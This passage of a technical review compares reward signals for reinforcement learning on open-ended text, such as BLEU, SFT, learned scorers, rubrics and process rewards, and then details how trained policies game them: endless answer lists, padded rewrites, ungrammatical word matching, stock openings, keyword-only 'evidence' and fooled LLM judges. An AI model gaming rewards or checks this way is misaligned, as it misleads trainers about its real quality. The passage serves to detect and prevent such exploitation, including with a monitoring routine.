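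| Training | BLEUBERI | RLVRR paper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2 | 8.9 |
| SFT, main run | 22.1 | 53.2 |
| SFT, 1,250 steps | 31.4 | – |
| BLEU reward | 29.3 | 44.1 |
| Reward model | 29.8 | 53.5 |
| Developer's own chat version | 37.9 | 37.1 |

The scores for the untrained model differ, perhaps because of the prompt format, but those for the developer's chat version nearly match, so a rough comparison seems safe.

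The choice of benchmarks cannot explain the conflict, because it appears on this single test. The BLEU-trained model scores 7.2 points above the SFT model in BLEUBERI and 9.1 points below it in the RLVRR experiments. BLEU does not seem to have failed in the RLVRR experiments, since the model trained with it scored 14.8 points higher than the one in BLEUBERI. But the SFT model scored 31.1 points higher, so the conflict comes mainly from how much better SFT worked in the RLVRR experiments.

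Jiang and colleagues' main SFT run went through 10,000 examples three times, at four times the learning rate that Chang and colleagues used for a single pass through 5,000. The longer BLEUBERI run tests whether this difference explains the disagreement, at least for the number of passes, and it puts SFT ahead of BLEU on both Qwen models. Too little SFT can thus account for the direction of the disagreement but not its full size, since the longer run went through more examples than Jiang and colleagues' run and still reached only 31.4.

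The reference answers may account for much of the rest. GPT-4o-mini wrote all of them for the RLVRR experiments. In BLEUBERI, 45.2% were human-written answers from older datasets, and none was longer than 512 tokens. SFT teaches the model to reproduce the reference, including its faults, whereas a BLEU reward only ranks responses that the policy already writes. Better references should therefore help SFT more, but neither study tested this. Chang and colleagues trained with BLEU on references from five other models but did not run SFT on them. Jiang and colleagues switched to references from Llama3-70B-Instruct, which lowered the SFT score from 26.7 to 24.8 on the 3B model, but they did not repeat the BLEU run.

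In BLEUBERI, models trained with BLEU as the reward scored 4.6 points lower with random training prompts than with hard ones. The RLVRR experiments drew their prompts at random, which probably lowered BLEU's scores there. BLEUBERI has no SFT run on random prompts, however, so it is unclear whether prompt selection would change the gap between BLEU and SFT.

The GRPO learning rate in the RLVRR experiments was half that in BLEUBERI. The low rate alone is unlikely to explain the BLEU result in the RLVRR experiments, since RLVRR and the reward model both beat SFT on equal data at that rate. BLEU might still need a different learning rate, but neither study varied it. Jiang and colleagues also do not state whether they smoothed BLEU, which affects how often a group gets no useful signal.

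The two studies seem to disagree less than their headline results suggest. When SFT gets enough training, neither study gives good evidence that a BLEU reward works better than SFT, and both suggest that it works somewhat worse on Qwen models. The main evidence for a rule-based reward over SFT comes from RLVRR, which only its developers have tested in these comparisons.

### Small trained scorers and rubrics

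Li and colleagues compared ROUGE-L, BERTScore and a 3-billion-parameter reward model with PrefBERT, their 150-million-parameter learned scorer that also reads the reference answer. The policies started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and the prompts came from three collections, including questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. GPT-4 rated the answers to the full test set from 1 to 5. Four of the authors rated answers to 150 prompts without seeing the models' names.

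| Training | GPT-4 rating | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 3.21 |
| SFT | 2.59 | 1.93 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 |
| Reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 |

According to GPT-4, training on either similarity score made the model worse, while training with PrefBERT worked as well as training with a reward model 20 times its size. The human raters disliked the very long answers from the model trained with the reward model. They ranked the PrefBERT-trained model first among the trained models, but only 0.05 points ahead of the one trained on ROUGE-L.

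That small margin may be a reporting error. PrefBERT's human ratings on the three collections were 3.55, 3.6 and 3.5, so their average cannot be the reported 3.36. Weighting the collections equally, as the sampling did, gives averages of 3.55 for PrefBERT and 3.20 for ROUGE-L. PrefBERT also had a larger share of answers rated 4 or higher, at 51% to 42%, but this figure has the same inconsistency.

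ROUGE-L gave a weak training signal. Its reward rose by only 0.05 over the whole run, and the policy trained on it often gave generic answers. PrefBERT's policy used headings, lists or other markdown in 81% of answers, compared with 22% for ROUGE-L, and the raters often remarked on how readable its answers were. Some of PrefBERT's lead may therefore come from layout, which a style check could reward without a trained model. No run combined ROUGE-L with such a check.

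These results also fit the explanation that SFT's performance depends on its references. Li and colleagues attribute the poor SFT scores partly to the casual and sometimes wrong Reddit answers the model learned to copy. ROUGE-L, which rewarded similarity to the same weak references, did much less damage and beat SFT by a wide margin. In the RLVRR experiments, where the references were uniform GPT-4o-mini answers, SFT beat BLEU.

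Rubrics can also reward content without comparing wording. *QuRL* (Wei, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses online sources to automatically build a rubric covering facts and writing quality for each question, and this rubric provides the reward in GRPO. The paper reports an improvement of 17.0 points "total" on its benchmark, but a total may add up several scores, so it isn't comparable with the averages above. The RLVRR experiments offer a more direct comparison, in which an LLM judge with a rubric did about as well as a reward model and 2.6 points worse than RLVRR on Qwen2.5-7B. However, the judge was a small model, and a stronger one might do better.

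### What the rewards cost

Jiang and colleagues timed each reward on the 3B model, using eight A800 processors. A training step took 121.6 seconds with random rewards, which need almost no computation.

| Reward | Added time per step |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.67% |
| RLVRR | 0.71% |
| LLM judge | 6.05% |
| RLPR | 6.43% |
| Reward model | 8.28% |

The difference in scoring time alone is much greater. Chang and colleagues measured 0.0008 seconds to score one response with a fast implementation of BLEU and 0.0393 seconds with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, nearly 50 times as long. But most of a training step is spent generating responses and updating the policy, so faster scoring saves little time.

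RLVRR takes 9.2 seconds less per step than the reward model. A run has about 78 steps if the batch size of 128 counts prompts and 625 if it counts rollouts, so RLVRR saves between 12 minutes and 1.6 hours of the whole machine's time per run. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, that is worth $3 to $26. Preparing RLVRR's data cost an estimated $21.36, excluding the first reference for each prompt. Rewriting the 100,000 original responses with GPT-4o-mini would have cost about $42 more at the same rates.

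An LLM judge can also be cheap. At the prices Jiang and colleagues paid for GPT-4o-mini, 80,000 gradings would cost about $17 if each took 1,000 tokens of input and 100 of output. A larger judge could cost many times more, and the cost grows with every pass through the data, whereas keywords are a one-time expense.

Cost is therefore a weak reason to choose rules if a team can download a suitable reward model. It matters more when no reward model covers the subject or language, because collecting tens of thousands of comparisons costs far more than any figure above. A reward model also occupies processor memory throughout the run, and it can lengthen the run further if it encourages long responses. Li and colleagues' 3B policy took 10 hours longer to train with the reward model than with the other rewards.

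### Process reward models and steps in prose

Training a process reward model requires examples with every step labeled. In mathematics, a person can mark each line of a solution as right or wrong. A program can also estimate a line's label by having a model finish the solution from that line many times and recording how often it reaches the correct answer. This method only works when there is a final answer that a program can check, which an explanation or a piece of advice doesn't have.

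Prose also lacks clear steps. Suppose a response reads, "Facebook became Meta in October 2021. It wanted a name that covered all its apps." An annotator could divide this into two sentences or three claims. Without the second sentence, the explanation would be incomplete, but it would contain no wrong step to penalise.

The division into steps also affects the advantages, since GRPO computes a token's advantage by adding the normalised scores of its own step and all later ones. If three good steps each have a normalised score of 0.5, the tokens in the first step get 1.5. If the policy splits each step in two and every half still scores 0.5, the tokens in the new first step get 3.0 for the same content. A policy could therefore raise its advantages by writing shorter sentences.

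DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1 but abandoned them, and its January 2025 paper gives three reasons. Fine-grained steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Finally, a learned process reward leads to reward hacking, which requires retraining the reward model and complicates training. This work centred on mathematics and code, where steps are easier to judge than in prose. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeat the concern about reward hacking in *Cliff* and add that process reward models need extensive data to work on new kinds of problem.

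None of the studies compared here trained a policy on open-ended text with a process reward model, so they don't show whether one would work better than rewards based on keywords or BLEU. Research on questions with checkable answers has produced process rewards that don't need step labels, and these are more plausible candidates for open-ended text than process rewards that do.

### Comparing the reasoning with a reference

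In *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision*, Gulluk and Gevaert (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions about medical images. The datasets contained only the answers, often just "yes" or "no", so two other models wrote the reference reasoning, while a third rejected steps it classified as wrong, until a chain reached the known answer.

The reward compares the policy's steps with the reference steps in order. A fixed model converts each step to an embedding, and the distance between two embeddings measures how different the steps are. Dynamic time warping (DTW) then finds the cheapest way to match the two sequences. If c(i, j) is the distance between the policy's step i and reference step j, the total distance up to that point is

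$$D(i,j) = c(i,j) + \min\big(D(i-1,j),\; D(i,j-1),\; D(i-1,j-1)\big)$$

The program fills a table much like the one for LCS, but it adds up differences instead of counting matches. Several steps in one sequence can match a single step in the other. The reward divides the final distance by the number of reference steps, m:

$$R_{\text{DTW}} = e^{-D/m}$$

Suppose the policy writes three steps and the reference has two. The policy's first two steps are at distances of 0.4 and 0.6 from the first reference step, and its third step is at a distance of 0.5 from the second reference step. If this is the matching with the smallest total distance, D is 1.5 and the reward is e^(−0.75), or 0.47. The matching must include every step, so an irrelevant extra step increases D and lowers the reward.

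After SFT, Gulluk and Gevaert applied GRPO with different combinations of scores. Mean accuracy over six sets of questions was as follows:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.598 |
| Format reward | 0.594 |
| Format and correct answer | 0.659 |
| Format, correct answer and DTW | 0.689 |

The DTW score improved accuracy on all six sets, by 0.011 to 0.046. The average improvement of 0.030 is about half of what the reward for correct answers had already added over SFT.

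The program adds the DTW score to the other two, and GRPO gives the same advantage to every token in the response. The DTW score therefore does not reward steps separately, although the paper calls it a process reward. It is closer to RLVRR's ordered keyword score, but uses embeddings instead of exact matches. This makes it easy to apply to prose, where the sentences of a response and a reference could serve as the steps.

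It is uncertain whether DTW would work on open-ended tasks, because every run with it also rewarded correct answers. Embeddings often fail to distinguish a statement from its denial. In these experiments, the check on the final answer could catch that error, but open-ended tasks have no such check. DTW's fixed order could also lower the score of a good answer, as it can with RLVRR's keywords.

### Finding the first mistake

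Han and colleagues ask a language model, which they call the teacher, to find only the first mistake in a wrong solution. They reason that judging the later steps adds little, since those steps build on an error. The teacher first solves the problem itself. If a program confirms its answer, the teacher uses its solution to judge the policy's rollouts. Otherwise, they train on that group of rollouts with ordinary GRPO.

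If one of four rollouts is correct, ordinary GRPO gives the tokens in that rollout an advantage of 1.73 and all other tokens −0.58. *Cliff* sets the advantage of tokens before the first mistake in each wrong rollout to zero, then subtracts a constant so that the average over all tokens is zero. If each rollout has 100 tokens and the mistakes begin after 80, 50 and 20 tokens, the constant is 0.22. Tokens in the correct rollout then get 1.52, those before a mistake −0.22, and those after it −0.79. The abstract says that the correct part of a wrong rollout receives positive advantages, but with the researchers' setting and rollouts of equal length, its advantages are still negative, though less so than those after the mistake.

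They report that this did 7% better than ordinary GRPO across 12 combinations of models and tasks, all in mathematics or code. The method depends on a reliable teacher. Three teachers given a correct reference solution agreed with the automatic check on 91% to 93% of 100 solutions that people had also judged. The strongest teacher placed the first mistake an average of 1.2 sentences from where people did, and the other two were off by an average of 3.3 and 3.8. When the reference solution was incorrect, agreement with the automatic check fell to 81% for the strongest teacher and to 60% and 51% for the others.

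This dependence is a serious obstacle for open-ended answers, because no program can confirm that the teacher's own explanation is right before the teacher starts judging. Treating everything after a mistake as suspect also suits prose poorly. If an explanation of Facebook's new name gives the wrong year in its first sentence and the right reasons in the next three, *Cliff* would discourage the reasons as well as the year.

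## How models exploit these rewards, and what stops them

Training raises the score that the reward program computes, even where that score is wrong. When the reward was plain keyword coverage, the policy in the RLVRR experiments wrote very long responses that contained many keywords. A 0.5B model rewarded only for format kept producing the required tags but lost nearly all its accuracy. Other exploits add different things to a response, so detecting them takes different warning signs and preventing them takes different changes to the reward.

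### Listing many candidates

If a reward gives credit for any correct item, a policy can raise its score by listing several answers. In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on open medical questions with short reference answers. The model received the correctness reward if the reference appeared anywhere in its answer, and it began to put several answers in the box meant for one. An LLM judge instructed to penalise multiple answers marked 43.2% of responses correct before training and 25.2% afterwards.

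In other runs, the model had to list possible answers, most likely first, because a doctor usually considers more than one. One reward gave 1 if any item contained the reference answer. Another gave 1/r, where r is the position of the first correct item. Under both, adding items after the correct one doesn't lower the reward. The table shows the average length of the lists after training, and the average position of the correct answer under the any-item reward.

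| Starting model | Items, any-item reward | Position of correct answer | Items, 1/r reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 808 | 4.5 | 735 |
| Qwen3-4B | 801 | 8.7 | 5.8 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 831 | 6.0 | 814 |
| m1-7B | 773 | 7.4 | 719 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.9 | 2.1 | 17.0 |
| AlphaMed-7B | 4.8 | 1.8 | 5.5 |

A list of 800 items scores no higher than the same list cut off after the correct answer, so the reward didn't discourage the extra items, but it doesn't explain why the models produced them. Taveekitworachai and colleagues suspect that the models began repeating themselves towards the end and became less likely to produce the token that ends generation. Some models wrote long lists without being trained on lists. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the original Qwen2.5-7B averaged 186 items and another medical model, MedGemma 4B, averaged 483. The reward probably did more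 to let an existing fault spread than to teach the models a new behavior.

The large gap between the list's length and the correct answer's position is a clear sign of this problem. To shorten the lists, the researchers multiplied the reward by

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - \lambda(L - 1)\big)$$

where L is the number of items and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.3, one item keeps the full reward, two keep 70%, three keep 40%, and five or more earn nothing. They applied this to four of the models under the any-item reward. Lists shrank to between 1.2 and 1.4 items, but the share containing a correct answer, according to the LLM judge, fell from between 57% and 66% to between 27% and 34%.

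Part of that fall is harmless, since a list of 800 items has many chances to be right by luck. But AlphaMed's lists averaged only 4.8 items before the penalty, and its accuracy still fell from 57.3% to 33.6%. The penalty was too strong for a task that asks for alternatives. Suppose the first two items have a combined chance s of containing the answer. Adding a third item with chance p raises the expected reward only if 0.4(s + p) > 0.7s, which requires p to be more than three quarters of s. This is impossible when the list puts more likely answers first, because p is then at most half of s. A weaker penalty of λ = 0.1, tried on Qwen2.5-7B with the 1/r reward, still cut lists from 4.7 items to 1.5 and accuracy from 55.0% to 36.0%.

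Changing the training data did less harm. Mixing multiple-choice questions with the list questions cut the average length of Qwen2.5-7B's lists under the 1/r reward from 17.0 items to 4.9, and accuracy on lists fell only from 61.6% to 57.3%. Under the any-item reward, however, the same change lengthened the lists from 5.9 items to 10.4, so mixing does not reliably control length.

A penalty does less damage if it allows a reasonable number of items. *AffectGPT-R1* trains a model to name the emotions of a person in a video clip. *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the same work. The reward program merges synonyms, maps each word to a broader group of emotions, and computes an F-score between the groups in the answer and those in the reference. If the reference is "happy, surprised", the answer "joyful, surprised" scores 1. So does "happy, joyful,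 cheerful, glad, delighted, surprised", because the first five words count as one group.

The F-score also pays for some guessing. If an answer covers a groups, the reference covers b, and they share c, the score is F = 2c/(a + b). Adding a word from a new group, with a chance p of being right, changes the expected score to

$$\frac{2(c + p)}{a + b + 1}$$

This is higher than before when p is greater than F/2. A policy that scores 0.68 therefore gains from any guess with more than a 34% chance of being right. An F-score limits term lists much better than recall does, but it doesn't stop a policy from adding doubtful terms.

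Lian and colleagues tested three penalties that multiply the score. Here n is the number of words in the answer and m is the number in the reference. All three leave the score unchanged until n exceeds m. With a reference of three words, they give:

| Words in the answer | 1/(n − m + 1) | m/n | log m / log n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
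| 9 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The logarithmic penalty is the mildest here, but it is too harsh when the reference has only one word. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so a two-word answer gets no reward. A program that uses this formula should treat one-word references separately.

All three penalties stopped the overlong answers and lowered the model's score only slightly. It scored 68.39 without a penalty, 68.05 with the logarithmic one, 67.79 with m/n and 67.60 with the strictest, which also caused what the paper calls reward degradation. Over three runs, m/n averaged 68.05 and the logarithmic penalty 68.00, so performance gives no reason to prefer either. Without reinforcement learning, the model scored 62.52. The penalties may have reduced answer quality even less than these scores suggest, because the test uses the same F-score that the unpenalised model had learned to exploit. The papers report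 only whether answers were overlong, not their word counts, so it is unclear how much shorter they became.

Training also lowered the average score on four tests of whether a speaker's attitude is positive or negative, from 84.2 to 83.0. Lian and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the model's habit of naming many subtle emotions where one plain word would do. *AffectGPT-R1* also dropped the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, because the penalty held back performance. Dropping it may have made the habit easier to learn, but no run tested that.

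### Padding a response to match more terms

A policy can also hide its extra candidates inside ordinary sentences. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that rewrites search queries on a short-video platform, using the last video the person watched. If someone watches a clip about bread and searches for "starter", a useful rewrite would be "sourdough starter recipe". The platform's own relevance model scores the rewrite against videos that users clicked and videos that they ignored, and the reward increases as the clicked videos score higher relative to the ignored ones.

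The rewriter learned to add hedging clauses that mentioned several possible meanings, roughly like "sourdough starter recipe, or feeding schedule, or which jar to use". The relevance model, though trained, slightly favours shared words. Clicked videos tended to cover more topics than ignored ones, so the extra terms raised their scores more. A second fault was that the system cut every rewrite at 30 tokens before scoring it, so a rewrite that ran past the limit was not penalised.

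During a pilot, the average length crept up from week to week, and the share of rewrites that reached the limit rose sharply. The reward was still improving at the time. Wen and colleagues then multiplied it by a penalty:

$$\min\left(\frac{25}{L},\; 1\right)^{0.05} \times 0.98^{\,\text{cut}}$$

where L is the length in tokens and "cut" is 1 if the rewrite reached the limit and 0 otherwise. A complete rewrite of 28 tokens keeps 99.4% of its reward. One that runs into the limit keeps 97.1%. They then trained two models on the same week of data, one with the penalty and one without:

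| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 27.56 | 22.89 |
| Share cut off at the limit | 82% | 38% |
| Relevance to clicked videos | 0.374 | 0.394 |
| Total reward | 1.334 | 1.352 |

A penalty of at most 3% cut the share of truncated rewrites by more than half. Small penalties can work when the gains from padding are also small, because training depends on which of two similar responses scores higher. Total reward also rose by about 1.3%, but avoiding truncation would account for the entire rise if the total includes the penalty for both models, as the paper's definition implies. The relevance score excludes the penalty, so its rise is better evidence that shorter rewrites were also more useful.

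*An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models exploited a reward for longer solutions. The study also uses a reward for the number of reasoning actions in a solution, which stops rising at a preset maximum.

The policy still has an incentive to pad when an LLM judge replaces the program. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo et al., 2026) trained models to write instructions and rewarded those in which a judge found no failure serious enough to prevent the goal from being achieved. Leaving out a necessary step counts as a failure, as does severe vagueness. In one example, a recipe for glazed nuts fails because it leaves out the cooking times and when the lid should be on. Adding detail makes such failures less likely, and the prompt fixes the number of steps but not their length, so the policy has a reason to write longer steps.

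Models can also exploit LLM judges. Taveekitworachai and colleagues trained a model using an LLM judge to decide which list items were correct, and it averaged 48.7% on a score for ranking the right answer highly. A second model, trained with a simplified version of the judge's instructions, averaged 26.2%, even though its training reward was higher. It had learned to write vague items, or items that grouped several answers, and the simplified judge accepted them.

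### Matching words at the expense of prose

ROUGE-L does not test grammar. For the reference "the drug lowers blood pressure by widening vessels", the rollout "the drug blood pressure by widening vessels" scores 0.93 because all seven of its words match in order, even though it lacks a main verb. The correct, fluent paraphrase from the earlier example, "the drug widens vessels and lowers blood pressure", scores 0.625.

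In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) measured the damage this can do. They trained a news summarisation model in three ways, and people rated the readability of its summaries from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-L | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| Word by word | 35.49 | 6.76 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 39.08 | 4.18 |
| Both together | 36.90 | 7.04 |

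The model trained only on ROUGE-L had the best ROUGE-L score but by far the least readable summaries, which often ended in short, broken sentences. Combining the reward with word-by-word training kept less than half of the gain in ROUGE-L but produced the most readable summaries of the three models.

Today's policies start from much stronger language models, and GRPO usually penalizes drift from the starting model, which serves a similar purpose. The blind comparison in *BLEUBERI* suggests that a collapse like the one in 2017 probably did not happen there, although the annotators did not rate readability separately.

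Adding word-by-word training can still help in long runs. Wen and colleagues compared a loss that only separates better rewrites from worse ones with a mixture that also trains the model to reproduce the better ones. After 10,000 steps with the first loss, the average log-probability of the better rewrites had fallen from −20 to −100, so the model had become far less likely to write them. With the mixture, the average rose to −10. The mixture also included a third term, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of word-by-word training.

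Stock phrases are a milder problem that readers may overlook. Suppose the references were written by a chatbot that often begins its answers with "Certainly! Here is a short explanation". A 40-word rollout that matches 15 words of a 46-word reference has a ROUGE-L score of 0.35. If the rollout adds the same six-word opening, and none of those six words already matched, its score rises to 0.46. The opening adds no information, but GRPO would strongly favour rollouts that include it.

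A program can detect this by counting how many rollouts begin with the same three words. Deleting stock openings and closings from the references before training removes the incentive. In the example, the rollout would then score 0.375 without the opening and 0.35 with it.

### Naming evidence without using it

A designer may try to prevent bad answers by adding a keyword check for good reasoning. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, tested such a check on models that receive an image and a question and should answer if the question is harmless but refuse if it is risky.

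They compared three rewards. The first scored the structure of the response and strongly favoured refusals. The second added keyword matching against a reference answer. The third added another keyword check, for evidence from the image, along with penalties for invented details. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then judged what share of the responses exploited the reward. These are the results for a model with 2 billion parameters:

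| Reward | Clear cases | Ambiguous cases |
|---|---|---|
| Structure and refusal | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| With answer keywords | 25.5% | 30.6% |
| With answer and evidence keywords | 27.7% | 36.7% |

Adding answer keywords to the reward reduced exploitation by about 17 points on both clear and ambiguous cases. A model that refused everything could no longer score well, because a refusal contains few of the words in a helpful answer. Adding evidence keywords then increased exploitation by 2.2 points on clear cases and 6.1 on ambiguous ones.

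The second check failed because a response can name objects without using them. A response that mentions a knife and a chopping board could earn credit for evidence and still refuse a harmless question about cooking. A denial that contains every required keyword exploits the same weakness. Yao and colleagues conclude that adding information to a reward helps only if the check is reliable. However, the experiment changed two things at once, because the third reward also introduced the penalties for invented details. The 2.2-point difference is also small, and the judge that identified exploitation was a model.

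On questions about charts, using a model to judge whether the evidence was in the image reduced exploitation. The task was different, so this result isn't directly comparable with the keyword check, but it suggests that something has to check the response's claims, as with false statements in prose.

Larger models exploited the first reward less. The rate on clear cases fell from 42.6% with 2 billion parameters to 18.3% with 32 billion. But the judge found the responses of the largest model, the 32B, worse than those of the SFT model it started from in 54.9% of comparisons. When the reward used answer keywords, that share fell to 26.4%.

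The training algorithm can also limit how strongly an error in the reward affects the policy. In a deliberately extreme test, the reward was +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for everything else. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so if one of eight rollouts contains the phrase, its advantage is 2.65, the same as if the rewards had been 1 and 0. RLOO, a related algorithm, subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts without dividing, which gives an advantage of 6. The policy exploited the reward in 48% to 53% of responses after GRPO training and in 67% to 68% after RLOO. Dividing by the standard deviation may explain part of this difference, but changing the algorithm does not make up for a faulty reward, since about half the responses still exploited it after GRPO training.

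### A monitoring routine

The total reward doesn't reliably show whether a model is exploiting it. Across all the models Taveekitworachai and colleagues trained, the correlation between the final training reward and the final test result was −0.27. Those models used several different rewards, which weakens the comparison, but useful rewards should have produced a higher correlation. When Yao and colleagues rewarded only the format of answers about charts, the reward rose to 4.7 times its starting value, while accuracy rose to 1.1 times its starting value.

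Each score's curve should show its value before weights and penalties are applied. If a curve includes a length penalty, a drop could mean that responses are getting longer, that their content is getting worse, or both.

Besides length, it helps to track repetition and stock openings. This function measures all three in a batch of rollouts:

```python
from collections import Counter

def repeated_runs(words, n=4):
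    runs = [tuple(words[i:i + n]) for i in range(len(words) - n + 1)]
    return 1 - len(set(runs)) / len(runs) if runs else 0.0

def habits(rollouts):
    texts = [r.lower().split() for r in rollouts]
    openings = Counter(tuple(t[:3]) for t in texts)
    return {
        "mean length": sum(len(t) for t in texts) / len(texts),
        "repetition": sum(repeated_runs(t) for t in texts) / len(texts),
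        "same opening": openings.most_common(1)[0][1] / len(texts),
    }
```

The second value is the share of four-word runs that repeat an earlier run in the same response. It would catch a list that loops, but not a list of 800 different diseases, so tasks that produce lists also need a count of items. The third value is the share of rollouts with the most common opening. It should be measured across many prompts, because responses to one prompt often begin alike for good reasons. Running the function on the untrained policy and on the references gives a normal range for each value.

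None of these measurements can detect a fluent, concise answer that is wrong. To catch such answers, a judge model that isn't part of the reward should grade a sample of responses from each saved version of the trained model by checking their claims, preferably against a reference answer. A judge that also wrote the references and keywords may share their mistakes, so a model from another developer is a better choice.

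Such a judge can reveal a serious decline even if it makes mistakes. The 8B judge in *How2Everything* agreed with human annotators 80.5% of the time. If its errors are equally common on good and bad responses, a true fall of 20 points in the share of good answers would appear as a fall of about 12. With 400 responses from each version, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points, so the judge would detect that fall but would miss a true fall of 5 points. People should still grade the responses with the highest rewards, in case the policy has learned to produce bad responses that both the program and the judge accept.

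It also helps to compare the trained model with the one before reinforcement learning (the SFT model) on the same prompts. Yao and colleagues select the prompts on which the trained model earns a higher reward than the SFT model and measure the share of its responses there that exploit the reward. If, for example, 30% of all its responses do so, but 40% of those with a higher reward do, then the gains in reward come disproportionately from bad responses. The researchers take this pattern as evidence that training created new failures, but the SFT model may already have failed on the same prompts. Grading both models' responses would show whether it had.

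If a check fails, the safest response is to return to an earlier version of the model, change one part of the reward, and train again on the same data, as Wen and colleagues did with their penalty. Adding several new scores at once can make the model worse. In *AffectGPT-R1*, the model scored 62.5 before reinforcement learning, 66.5 after training with the accuracy and format rewards, and 59.5 after training with all five rewards.

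A team that retrains its model regularly can turn these checks into a fixed rule. After the pilot, Wen and colleagues accepted a new version only if three measures of reward improved on the following week's data and four other measurements stayed within set limits. Those four were length, the share of rewrites cut off, and two measures of how the model spreads its probability over possible words. Over five months, they accepted 16 of 20 versions. They rejected one because its main reward had fallen and three because one of the other four measurements was outside its limits, although their rewards had barely changed. In all three cases, the version trained on the next week's data did not have the same problem.
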